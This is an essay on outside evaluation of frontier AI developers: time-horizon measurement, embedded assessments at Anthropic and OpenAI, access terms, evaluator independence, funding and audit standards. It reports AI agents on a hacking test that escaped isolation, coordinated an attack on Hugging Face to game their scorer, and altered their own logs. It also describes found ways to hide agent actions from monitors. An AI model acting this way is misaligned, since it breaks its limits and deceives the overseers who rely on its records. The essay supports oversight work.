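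Within weeks, that was too few tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to find the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones.

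The small number of long tasks makes this worse. If a model completes 20 of 31, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from a little under half to about 80%. Writing more tasks would help, but each must take a skilled person a day or longer to complete, and a better model may arrive before the new tasks are ready.

Other outside groups have the same difficulty. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how much OpenAI's Astra can do without writing out the reasoning that developers check for bad intentions. Astra did so well on the researchers' tasks that they could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics tasks alone, so the two outside groups roughly agreed despite using different tests.

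Their forecasts did much worse. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached that level in 2026. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that evaluators can't reliably forecast what future models will do, and this is a good example.

A test can also make a model look better than it is. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes a widely used set of automated tests. Most such tests use tidy, self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can check. Lee points out that people in real jobs often have to work out what needs doing, and may disagree about whether it was done well.

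Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes time horizons badly misleading about research work. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's own figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, show how different real work can be:

| Length of research task for a person | Agents finished alone, March 2026 | Agents finished alone, October 2026 |
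| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On METR's tasks, a model from February had an even chance of completing 12-hour tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents still needed help with most research tasks of 4 to 8 hours. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, and the agents' success rates at least doubled in seven months. But Naam is right that someone who knew only the time horizons would expect too much of the agents.

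One of the best arguments for insiders is that only a developer has records of what its models do day to day. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. But OpenAI produced and graded its own figures, and an outsider would want to check a sample of the tasks it counted as finished.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, use its records to investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises.

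The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack. Agents assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete within the rules, so they looked for ways to trick the software that scored them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board joined in anyway.

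The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent days trying to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on.

Any of this would have been hard to predict by testing one agent at a time. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, however long it ran. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less certain as testers move from one model to a whole system and then to several agents. A lower bound on what one agent can do may be far below what a thousand can do together.

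The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had tampered with the evidence. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained alterations. The investigators found only small, obvious alterations, which seemed aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### What the investigators couldn't check

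The investigators couldn't run the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out an obvious test of whether the model would still cheat on tasks it could solve honestly.

They also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 for the third visit, including some they already had. To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to its sender's transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Outside evaluators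 who depend on a developer for data can use this kind of check to test whether the data is complete, without relying on the developer's assurance.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts. Even if each contained only a million words, one person reading 1,300 of them at 250 words a minute would need more than 40 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had given an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

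The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to protect those agents, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Using an unrelated model would have reduced this risk, but not the risk of ordinary mistakes. This weakness is a reason to be less sure of the details, but not to prefer insiders, because OpenAI's staff would also have needed AI to get through so much text.

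The main findings look solid because they don't depend on subtle readings of a few passages. A count of 1,200 agents could be off by several dozen without changing the findings. The agents' motive is less certain, though they wrote about the scorer constantly.

The cause is still unknown. The questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on did not include how training had produced this behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would investigate the cause of such an incident by searching the training data for similar episodes and, ideally, running experiments that remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. OpenAI is much better placed to do this than any outside evaluator.

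OpenAI's own report drew partly on METR's work, so nobody can say how much OpenAI would have found or published alone.

### Finding faults and comparing companies

An earlier visit is clearer evidence that outsiders can find things insiders have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee was given access to some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and spent three weeks trying to defeat them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employee found several vulnerabilities nobody had known about, even though Anthropic's engineers had designed the systems and knew far more about them. This result doesn't show how many other vulnerabilities remained undiscovered.

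Outsiders can also look at several companies at once. In May METR published a study that used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. One conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The July attack wasn't quite that, since OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but hundreds of them spent days on a project nobody had given them. METR's warning therefore looks good in hindsight. Goldman would count this success, though one success isn't much of a track record.

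Government testers have worked on the same problems. The UK institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The institute describes such tests as "still nascent", partly because testers have to work out whether a model will misbehave rather than whether it can. A government's knowledge of hostile states helps less here, because the tests concern a model's own tendencies.

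### When the test is wrong

Evaluators make mistakes in designing tests as well as in interpreting the results. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the permitted route, so a model that obeyed the rules could score at most 60% to 70%. Someone who didn't know this might mistake the highest legitimate score for a mediocre one, and be impressed by an 80% that a model could get only by cheating. In July the impossible tasks also gave agents a reason to start looking for ways to cheat.

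METR's investigators made a more ordinary error when they took a recurring term in the agents' messages to mean a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had kept to the original plan of two days, they would presumably have published the mistake. An insider could probably have corrected it in a minute, which is a good reason for outsiders to spend time with the staff. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

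An outside test can also do harm if the model escapes the test environment. In September, five METR researchers described a monitor meant to make tests safer by blocking individual dangerous actions. According to their summary in METR's *Notes*, they set out the claims that must be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each, and the remaining gaps. METR asks developers for a similar kind of argument.

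### Time, money and people

Several of these weaknesses come from a shortage of time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio had only four days with Astra. Rushed evaluators tend to miss capabilities because finding the right tools takes time. In the results, a missed capability looks the same as one that isn't there.

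Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's understanding of what might stop further progress over the next 12 months changed several times during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and that METR had no confidence in its conclusion. If METR had left after six days, it would probably have published one of the views it later gave up.

The work is also expensive. The three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, or roughly

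400,000 ÷ (3 × 6) ≈ $22,000

per person per day. By October, according to TechRadar, OpenAI's median researcher was spending $2,400 a day on coding agents, and one at the 90th percentile $23,000. The outsiders therefore needed about as much computing as the company's heaviest users. OpenAI provided it free and raised their usage limits tenfold along the way. Few nonprofits could pay such bills for long, and in September and October spending inside OpenAI was rising fast.

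There aren't many outside evaluators either. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model long after release, or never. Meanwhile, OpenAI says its researchers' documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because it hired more people. No single outside group is likely to have every skill it needs, and Charnock and colleagues suggest combining several organisations where necessary.

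Almost all of this work depends on the developers' goodwill. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments of AI systems and companies since 2023, and 19 of them were partnerships with the company. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

METR admits this affects its work. While writing about the July attack, its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this concern influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator with no interest in being invited back could have written more freely, but might never have seen the transcripts.

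Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. Someone who has worked for a developer knows where its records are likely to be and which questions will embarrass it, but may have friends there or hope to return. Charnock and colleagues mention contractual cooling-off periods as one way to protect a developer's secrets. A period that kept an evaluator from working for any developer for a year or two after an assessment could also make her less tempted to please a future employer. But it would probably make her harder to recruit, because developers are the main employers of people with her skills.

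## What access and independence do outside evaluators need?

More time and money would fix some of these weaknesses. Others arise because developers limit what evaluators may see and what they may say afterwards. An evaluator may have full access without the right to publish what she learns, or may be free to publish but have only the access any customer gets.

### What each level of access lets an outsider check

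Anyone who pays for Larch, the invented model, can test the public version. If the developer claims that Larch never helps with hacking, an outsider can disprove this by getting it to help once. But if Larch refuses every time, she can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. Her testing also comes too late to prevent anything that went wrong while only the company was using Larch.

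At the next level of access, the outsider sends tasks over the internet to an early version of the model running on the developer's computers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates this practice at the company to the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders assess skills such as hacking and planning laboratory work, and tendencies such as deception. Some evaluators also get a version without the usual refusals. An outsider with both versions of Larch can find out whether it is harmless because it lacks a dangerous skill or only because its safeguards hold.

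A developer can go further and show evaluators the unedited chain of thought, the activity inside the model, the training data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An outsider can then check a claim such as "training did not teach Larch to hide things". Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one kind of training. A tester with only the finished model wouldn't have known that the rate had risen, and might not have seen any such thoughts, because a model can learn to stop writing them down.

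To check claims about what a company does, evaluators need access to its records and staff. METR had some of this access for its study of four developers, published in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies let METR read their internal models' raw chains of thought and answered METR's detailed questionnaire. The companies then decided which unpublished information METR could disclose.

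Even accurate records can mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal agents. Yet the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If Larch runs 50,000 tasks a day, 0.1% is 50 tasks, and the percentage doesn't show whether those tasks involve filing expenses or breaking into computers.

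Embedded evaluators can test the safeguards themselves. In March, METR's employee found that changing a single setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from a different program, which Anthropic's monitors ignored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The monitors also missed everything done by subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates parts of its task. Anthropic fixed that bug within a day. A reviewer of Anthropic's documents would have had little chance of finding either flaw.

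METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards. The researchers had not verified the patches, which is a drawback of temporary access.

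An outsider therefore needs more access to check some safety claims than others. If a developer says that Larch isn't capable enough to do serious damage, testing an early version is a reasonable check. If the developer says that Larch could do the damage but that its staff would notice and stop it, someone has to test the developer's monitoring too. As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on the second kind of claim, so the access that was adequate for GPT-4 is not enough for newer models.

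### Seven choices about embedded assessments

In September 2026, Charnock, Williams and six co-authors, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out what embedded assessments should involve. They identify seven choices that a developer and its evaluators must make.

| Choice | Their recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of agents inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and whether the models are aligned |
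| How to gather information | From systems, staff and documents, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
| How long to stay | Continuously |
| When to investigate further | After serious incidents or important changes |
| Which terms to settle beforehand | Access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What to publish | A detailed report at least every three months, from which the developer may remove only narrowly defined information |
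| Where to take serious concerns | To a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body |

They also want developers to grant requests for further information or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. Developers should reply publicly to each report, stating which recommendations they will follow and why they reject the rest.

The recommendation that evaluators stay continuously is the most demanding. A developer can budget for a visit of fixed length, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something interesting, and the systems they studied may change soon afterwards. Suppose a department switches off Larch's monitoring software at a random moment between visits. If evaluators visit once a year, they will arrive six months later on average. If they visit every quarter, the average delay is about six weeks, and with a permanent team it might be days.

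A developer that chooses when outsiders visit may invite them only when it expects good news. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to tidy up before each visit. Nuclear and food inspectors avoid both problems by arriving unannounced. Unannounced visits would be awkward at an AI company, which has to vet visitors and give them secure computers, but a team that already works there could easily make surprise checks.

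The evidence behind these recommendations comes from two short pilots and from practice in other industries. Nobody has compared a permanent team with regular visits at an AI company. A permanent team may also become too sympathetic to the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff of the evaluating organisation who work elsewhere should periodically review the team's findings. They also want evaluators to be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government, but they accept that this is hard to arrange while developers take part voluntarily.

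### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to these recommendations. OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, and the four organisations it chose are working under different terms.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject of the assessment | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Six people with near-employee access; no veto on publication; narrow redactions |
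| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models covertly work against OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; another test of its monitors to follow | METR sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models used only inside the company |
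| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes some of what it learns |

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers broad topics, so METR can follow up unexpected findings wherever they arise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. If Anthropic removes material from a report, METR can say publicly what kind of material it was and whether the removal seemed justified.

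Anthropic gives other outside evaluators less access than METR, the only one at the top of its three-level system. Organisations at the bottom, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those in the middle see more and can publish without approval. When Anthropic says that outsiders have tested a model, readers need to know which level it means. If a reviewer at the bottom level publishes nothing, it may have found nothing or something that Anthropic didn't want published.

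OpenAI's outside assessors will get deep access to a few subjects. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and training data, records of what the models wrote and what OpenAI rewarded during reinforcement learning, and the chance to question checkpoints. With this access, Apollo can investigate whether training rewarded models for working against the company, which no test of a finished model could settle. But the agreement covers only particular claims, models and periods, and Apollo has no right to pursue anything alarming it finds outside them.

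Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's explanation of an unusual rule, under which it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitor was switched off for a week in May, the evaluator can publish this if it finds evidence in the logs or if OpenAI confirms it in writing. If OpenAI declines, the evaluator can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

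Such a rule has a sensible basis, since people misremember things and evaluators misunderstand them, as METR's investigators did when they misread an agent's name at OpenAI. But Apollo can check the engineer's story independently only if its agreement covers the right logs, and asking OpenAI to confirm the story might reveal who told it. Requiring any second source, whether or not it is the company, would prevent most mistakes without giving the company a say in how much its employees' evidence counts.

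### Is this what Altman promised?

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) carries NPR's report of the criticism that followed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

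The lack of Slack access matters because employees may discuss a problem there long before anyone writes a report about it. Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that reviewed one of the company's risk assessments, could read Slack channels. None of OpenAI's human assessors will get that kind of access.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

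OpenAI is right that the industry has no accepted standard, but the company had proposals to work from. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions in September, and METR had published a plan for assessing alignment in October. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less expansive than that plan. OpenAI also doesn't need a standard to understand Altman's promise, because it knows what its employees can see. Transluce, which has good reason not to criticize OpenAI, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

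The critics are therefore right about the promise, at least for this first phase. OpenAI has instead linked the programme to the White House accord, which it describes, according to ITPro, as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is less demanding than what Altman asked for. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the accord but not the pledge, and he worries that the company is retreating from the pledge.

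The assessments may still be good at what they cover. Transluce doesn't need to read Slack to find out whether OpenAI's tests detect deception. But the programme is poorly suited to discovering a danger that neither OpenAI nor its assessors thought of when they drew up the agreements. Anthropic's missing filters on its contractor platforms were a danger of that kind.

Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. Transluce has promised to publish what further access it asked for during the pilot, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this information takes almost no effort and would help readers judge any assessment.

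### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

An evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still depend on it for access. METR, for instance, takes no money from developers but can't work inside one without an invitation.

In all five arrangements in the table, the developer chose the evaluator. This can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. For example, suppose five of ten evaluators miss 10% of serious flaws and the other five miss 50%. If the developer picked one at random, the evaluator would miss 30% of serious flaws on average. If the developer could tell from their earlier work which evaluators were lenient and picked one of those, the evaluator would miss 50%.

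There is little sign that Anthropic or OpenAI chose in this way. METR had said publicly that one of Anthropic's arguments was too weak to support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other outsider. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's choices credible. But a less scrupulous company could follow the same procedure and deliberately choose poor evaluators.

Each Transluce employee who will work in OpenAI's offices also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will handle secret models. Someone should still record how many candidates it rejects and why, because a company could use this power to keep out a persistent critic.

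The hope of being invited back may influence evaluators more than having been chosen in the first place. Transluce, for example, will probably be writing up its pilot while it negotiates the larger assessment with OpenAI. A multi-year agreement that the developer couldn't end early over a finding it disliked would remove much of the temptation to soften the report.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce and its staff are also taking no payment, while OpenAI covers their computing, equipment and workspace. Free computing is less of a temptation than a fee because nobody can spend it on salaries, but it lets the developer decide how much work the evaluator can do. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $22,000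 of computing per person per day, and at that rate a company could end an inquiry just by lowering a usage limit.

An evaluator that refuses payment has to find donors, who may have strong views about AI and may not give enough to hire the number of people the job needs. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who welcomes METR's access but says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with what the company produces.

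Krell sells security services, but his point about numbers is sound. Six people can still learn a lot by checking random samples, as long as the company doesn't choose the samples and the six don't claim to have checked everything.

### Other business with the developer

Even an evaluator who isn't paid for an assessment may hope to earn money from the developer in other ways, so the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions cover other business as well as the fee. Suppose a consulting firm reviews Larch's safety for a modest fixed fee and earns far more by installing Larch for its clients. The fee doesn't depend on the verdict, but a bad verdict would hurt the firm's installation business.

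Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, is the hardest of the four assessors to classify. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favour of its independence, but OpenAI might become interested again, and Goodfire's owners could lose a great deal of money by falling out with it.

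Goodfire's work may still be good. Engineers often need help from a specialist who is on their side, and OpenAI may learn more from Goodfire than from anyone else on the list. But that help is not a fourth independent verdict on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

Individuals as well as organisations can have conflicts of interest, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues think that banning anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude too many of the few qualified people. They prefer disclosure, which at least lets readers discount a report if they think the evaluator had reason to be lenient. Disclosure doesn't make the evaluator less biased, so it is weakest where readers have no other evidence.

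### What evaluators may publish, and what staff may tell them

Developers reserve the right to remove information from evaluators' reports, but some can remove much more than others. Anthropic can remove only a short list of things from the reports of METR's embedded team, including details of model architecture. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and any other non-public information. Embedded evaluators are there to learn things that aren't public, so OpenAI's right covers nearly everything they find.

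Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with some of their evaluators not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Such a promise is hard to enforce when the company has a broad right to remove confidential information, because almost any embarrassing fact about a company is also confidential. If Larch's monitoring software catches only 60% of unauthorised actions instead of 98%, the developer can truthfully say that publishing the figure would help attackers. A short list of what the company may remove leaves less room for such arguments, though a company could still interpret "model architecture" very broadly. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic had removed much of the best evidence from METR's November report on the pace of its research.

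Readers of a public summary are better off if the evaluator can at least say that something was left out. After the exercise at OpenAI in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't disclose what had been redacted, though they said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

The ban on publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI leaves a different gap. Transluce will study at least one such model and give its complete findings to the board committee that oversees safety, whose directors may act on them. But the public won't see those findings, even though the Hugging Face attack, one of the worst incidents so far, began during internal testing.

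Employees often know where the problems are. Von Arx told NPR that they "help you find your blind spots". Anthropic's encouragement to talk freely is much better than a list of approved names, because the people who know about an awkward problem may not be on the list. But the wording of an agreement isn't enough. METR had permission to interview Anthropic's staff for its 2025 review, yet had spoken to only one of them by the time it published.

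Employees who fear for their jobs may keep quiet even when they have permission to speak. Charnock and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where evaluators can't see them. They want agreements to preserve evaluators' right to report serious dangers to the authorities and to protect evaluators from retaliation by the developer and by their own employer. The developer's employees need the same protection, since evaluators' information often comes from them. A private channel to the evaluators would also help, if managers couldn't find out who had used it.

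### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers have reasons for some of these restrictions. Reuters reported, according to The Straits Times, that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The worry is plausible because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff could do this without stealing anything, since a researcher who learns at one company that a training method fails will still know it when she visits the other.

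The usual way to prevent leaks is to control what evaluators can take off site. At OpenAI, the two researchers worked under escort, on company devices that never left the premises. Lawyers in American patent cases work under similar controls when they examine an opponent's source code. They use a secured computer, every inspection is logged, and they can't take copies away. Working on site can be safer than remote testing, since nobody has to send a password for a secret model across the internet. Because evaluators will remember what they saw, their organization could also keep separate teams for rival companies and accept cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough terms, evaluators could be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

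Sampling protects secrets too. Training data is most valuable to a competitor in bulk, so a developer could let evaluators draw a few hundred training exercises at random. If 1% of the exercises reward cheating, a random sample of 300 has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of containing at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 26%. A small sample is therefore good at revealing a common problem and poor at revealing a rare one, provided the evaluators recognise a bad exercise when they see it.

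Outside evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If Larch's developer sees the questions, it can train the next version to pass the test, perhaps without meaning to. Apollo has suggested that early pilots could let developers run an evaluator's tests on their own checkpoints, which keeps the model secret but reveals the test to them.

Secure hardware could let an evaluator test a model without getting a copy of it or showing the developer the test questions. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions into a sealed part of a computer, which runs the test and releases only an agreed result, such as a score. Both sides have to trust the hardware and inspect the program that runs on it. They also need a way to confirm that the developer loaded the right model. For example, the computer could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model, a short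 code that changes if anyone alters the model, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in everyday use.

This method suits fixed tests with simple results. It is much less useful to an investigator who reads a puzzling transcript, asks an engineer about it and then decides what to look at next. A developer has to give people inside access for that sort of work.

### Legal exposure and cost

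A developer that invites evaluators in also creates evidence that could be used against it. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A plaintiff could demand an evaluator's findings in the same way. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, careful developers take on a legal risk that others can avoid by keeping evaluators out.

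Agreements can require the evaluator to warn the developer of such a demand and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Developers can also promise not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed limits, which removes a reason for evaluators to soften their reports. But Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk that an assessment finds something wrong. That seems fair, because a patient injured in one of Larch's hospital outages would be no better off if the developer had kept the cause from outsiders.

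One remedy they discuss, an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes any findings, would do more harm than good. It might persuade nervous companies to take part, but they would mostly use it after bad reviews, so the published reviews would give too favorable a picture. The clause would do less damage if the evaluator could always disclose that the assessment took place and that the developer withdrew, because readers could then draw their own conclusions.

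Assessments take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Much of this work is like taking on new employees, and standard contracts would make each arrangement cheaper than the last. A failure can cost much more. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody knows whether an embedded team would have prevented the incident, but it might well have asked why the monitors were not running on those tests.

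Evaluators need larger and steadier funding than donations and free computing provide. Developers could all pay into a fund whose independent managers would choose and pay the evaluators. If the fund kept 20 evaluators at each of five developers, at $600,000 a year per person, it would cost $60 million a year, or about 1.5% of the $3.9 billion that American agencies spent supervising banks in a single year.

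A common fund would stop a developer from paying an evaluator more for favorable findings. It wouldn't do much else unless developers also gave up the power to choose their evaluators, as the factories in the Gujarat trial had to. Contributions would need to be binding for several years, or a company that disliked a report could leave the fund.

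## Which standards could outside experts apply, and who can enforce them?

An evaluator with good access and steady funding still needs a standard for judging the developer. She can ask whether the company kept its own promises, whether its evidence supports its claims, or whether the risk is below a limit that someone else has set. A company can do well on one of these standards and badly on another.

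### Promises, evidence and limits

The developer of Larch, the invented model, might promise in its safety framework to release a model only if it does something unauthorised in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 test tasks. It might also promise to run monitoring software on all of the model's work inside the company. If an auditor repeats the count, gets 3, and finds the software running in every department, the company has kept both promises.

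Another evaluator looks at the evidence. The developer planted 200 unauthorised actions and the software caught 196, so the developer claims that the software catches 98% of such actions. With only four misses, the true miss rate could be from about 0.5% to 5% (a 95% confidence interval). At 5%, Larch would cause a hospital outage roughly every four years instead of every nine. If every planted action involved a stolen password, the test is also weak evidence about other kinds of action. She concludes that the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one the developer made. The developer could fix this by planting more actions of more kinds.

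Suppose the state bans running any system likely to cause a hospital outage more than once in 50 years. Larch's developer expects an outage every nine years, so it would break the limit even if every number in its safety case were correct. Meeting the limit with the same monitoring would require Larch to do something unauthorised in no more than about 0.5 of every 1,000 tasks, but the developer promised only to keep that rate below 5. Better tests could make the developer's evidence flawless, but that evidence would then prove that Larch is too dangerous under the state's limit.

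In its four reviews, METR mostly held Anthropic to a standard of evidence. Outsiders have had less chance to apply a limit on risk, because developers have mostly set their own limits. Scientists alone can't decide what the limit should be, since that depends on whose losses count and how much.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an auditor's verdict also need to know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

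| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor examines | What she might conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Most of what the company tells her | One system, usually for a few weeks, through remote access to several versions and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | That her samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving her | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months, with logs, unredacted safety cases and staff interviews | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its own release procedure |
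| AAL-3 (high) | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Any system, process or decision, over several years | The company has no hidden training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 (very high) | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | All of this plus the computer hardware, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to evade them |

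The higher levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about the part she examined. She might clear the public version of Larch while staff use a variant with wider permissions, or clear a version whose settings change the following week. An AAL-1 auditor who tested only Anthropic's public product wouldn't have noticed that its filters were off for contractors, and an AAL-2 auditor would have found this only if her sample included the contractor platforms.

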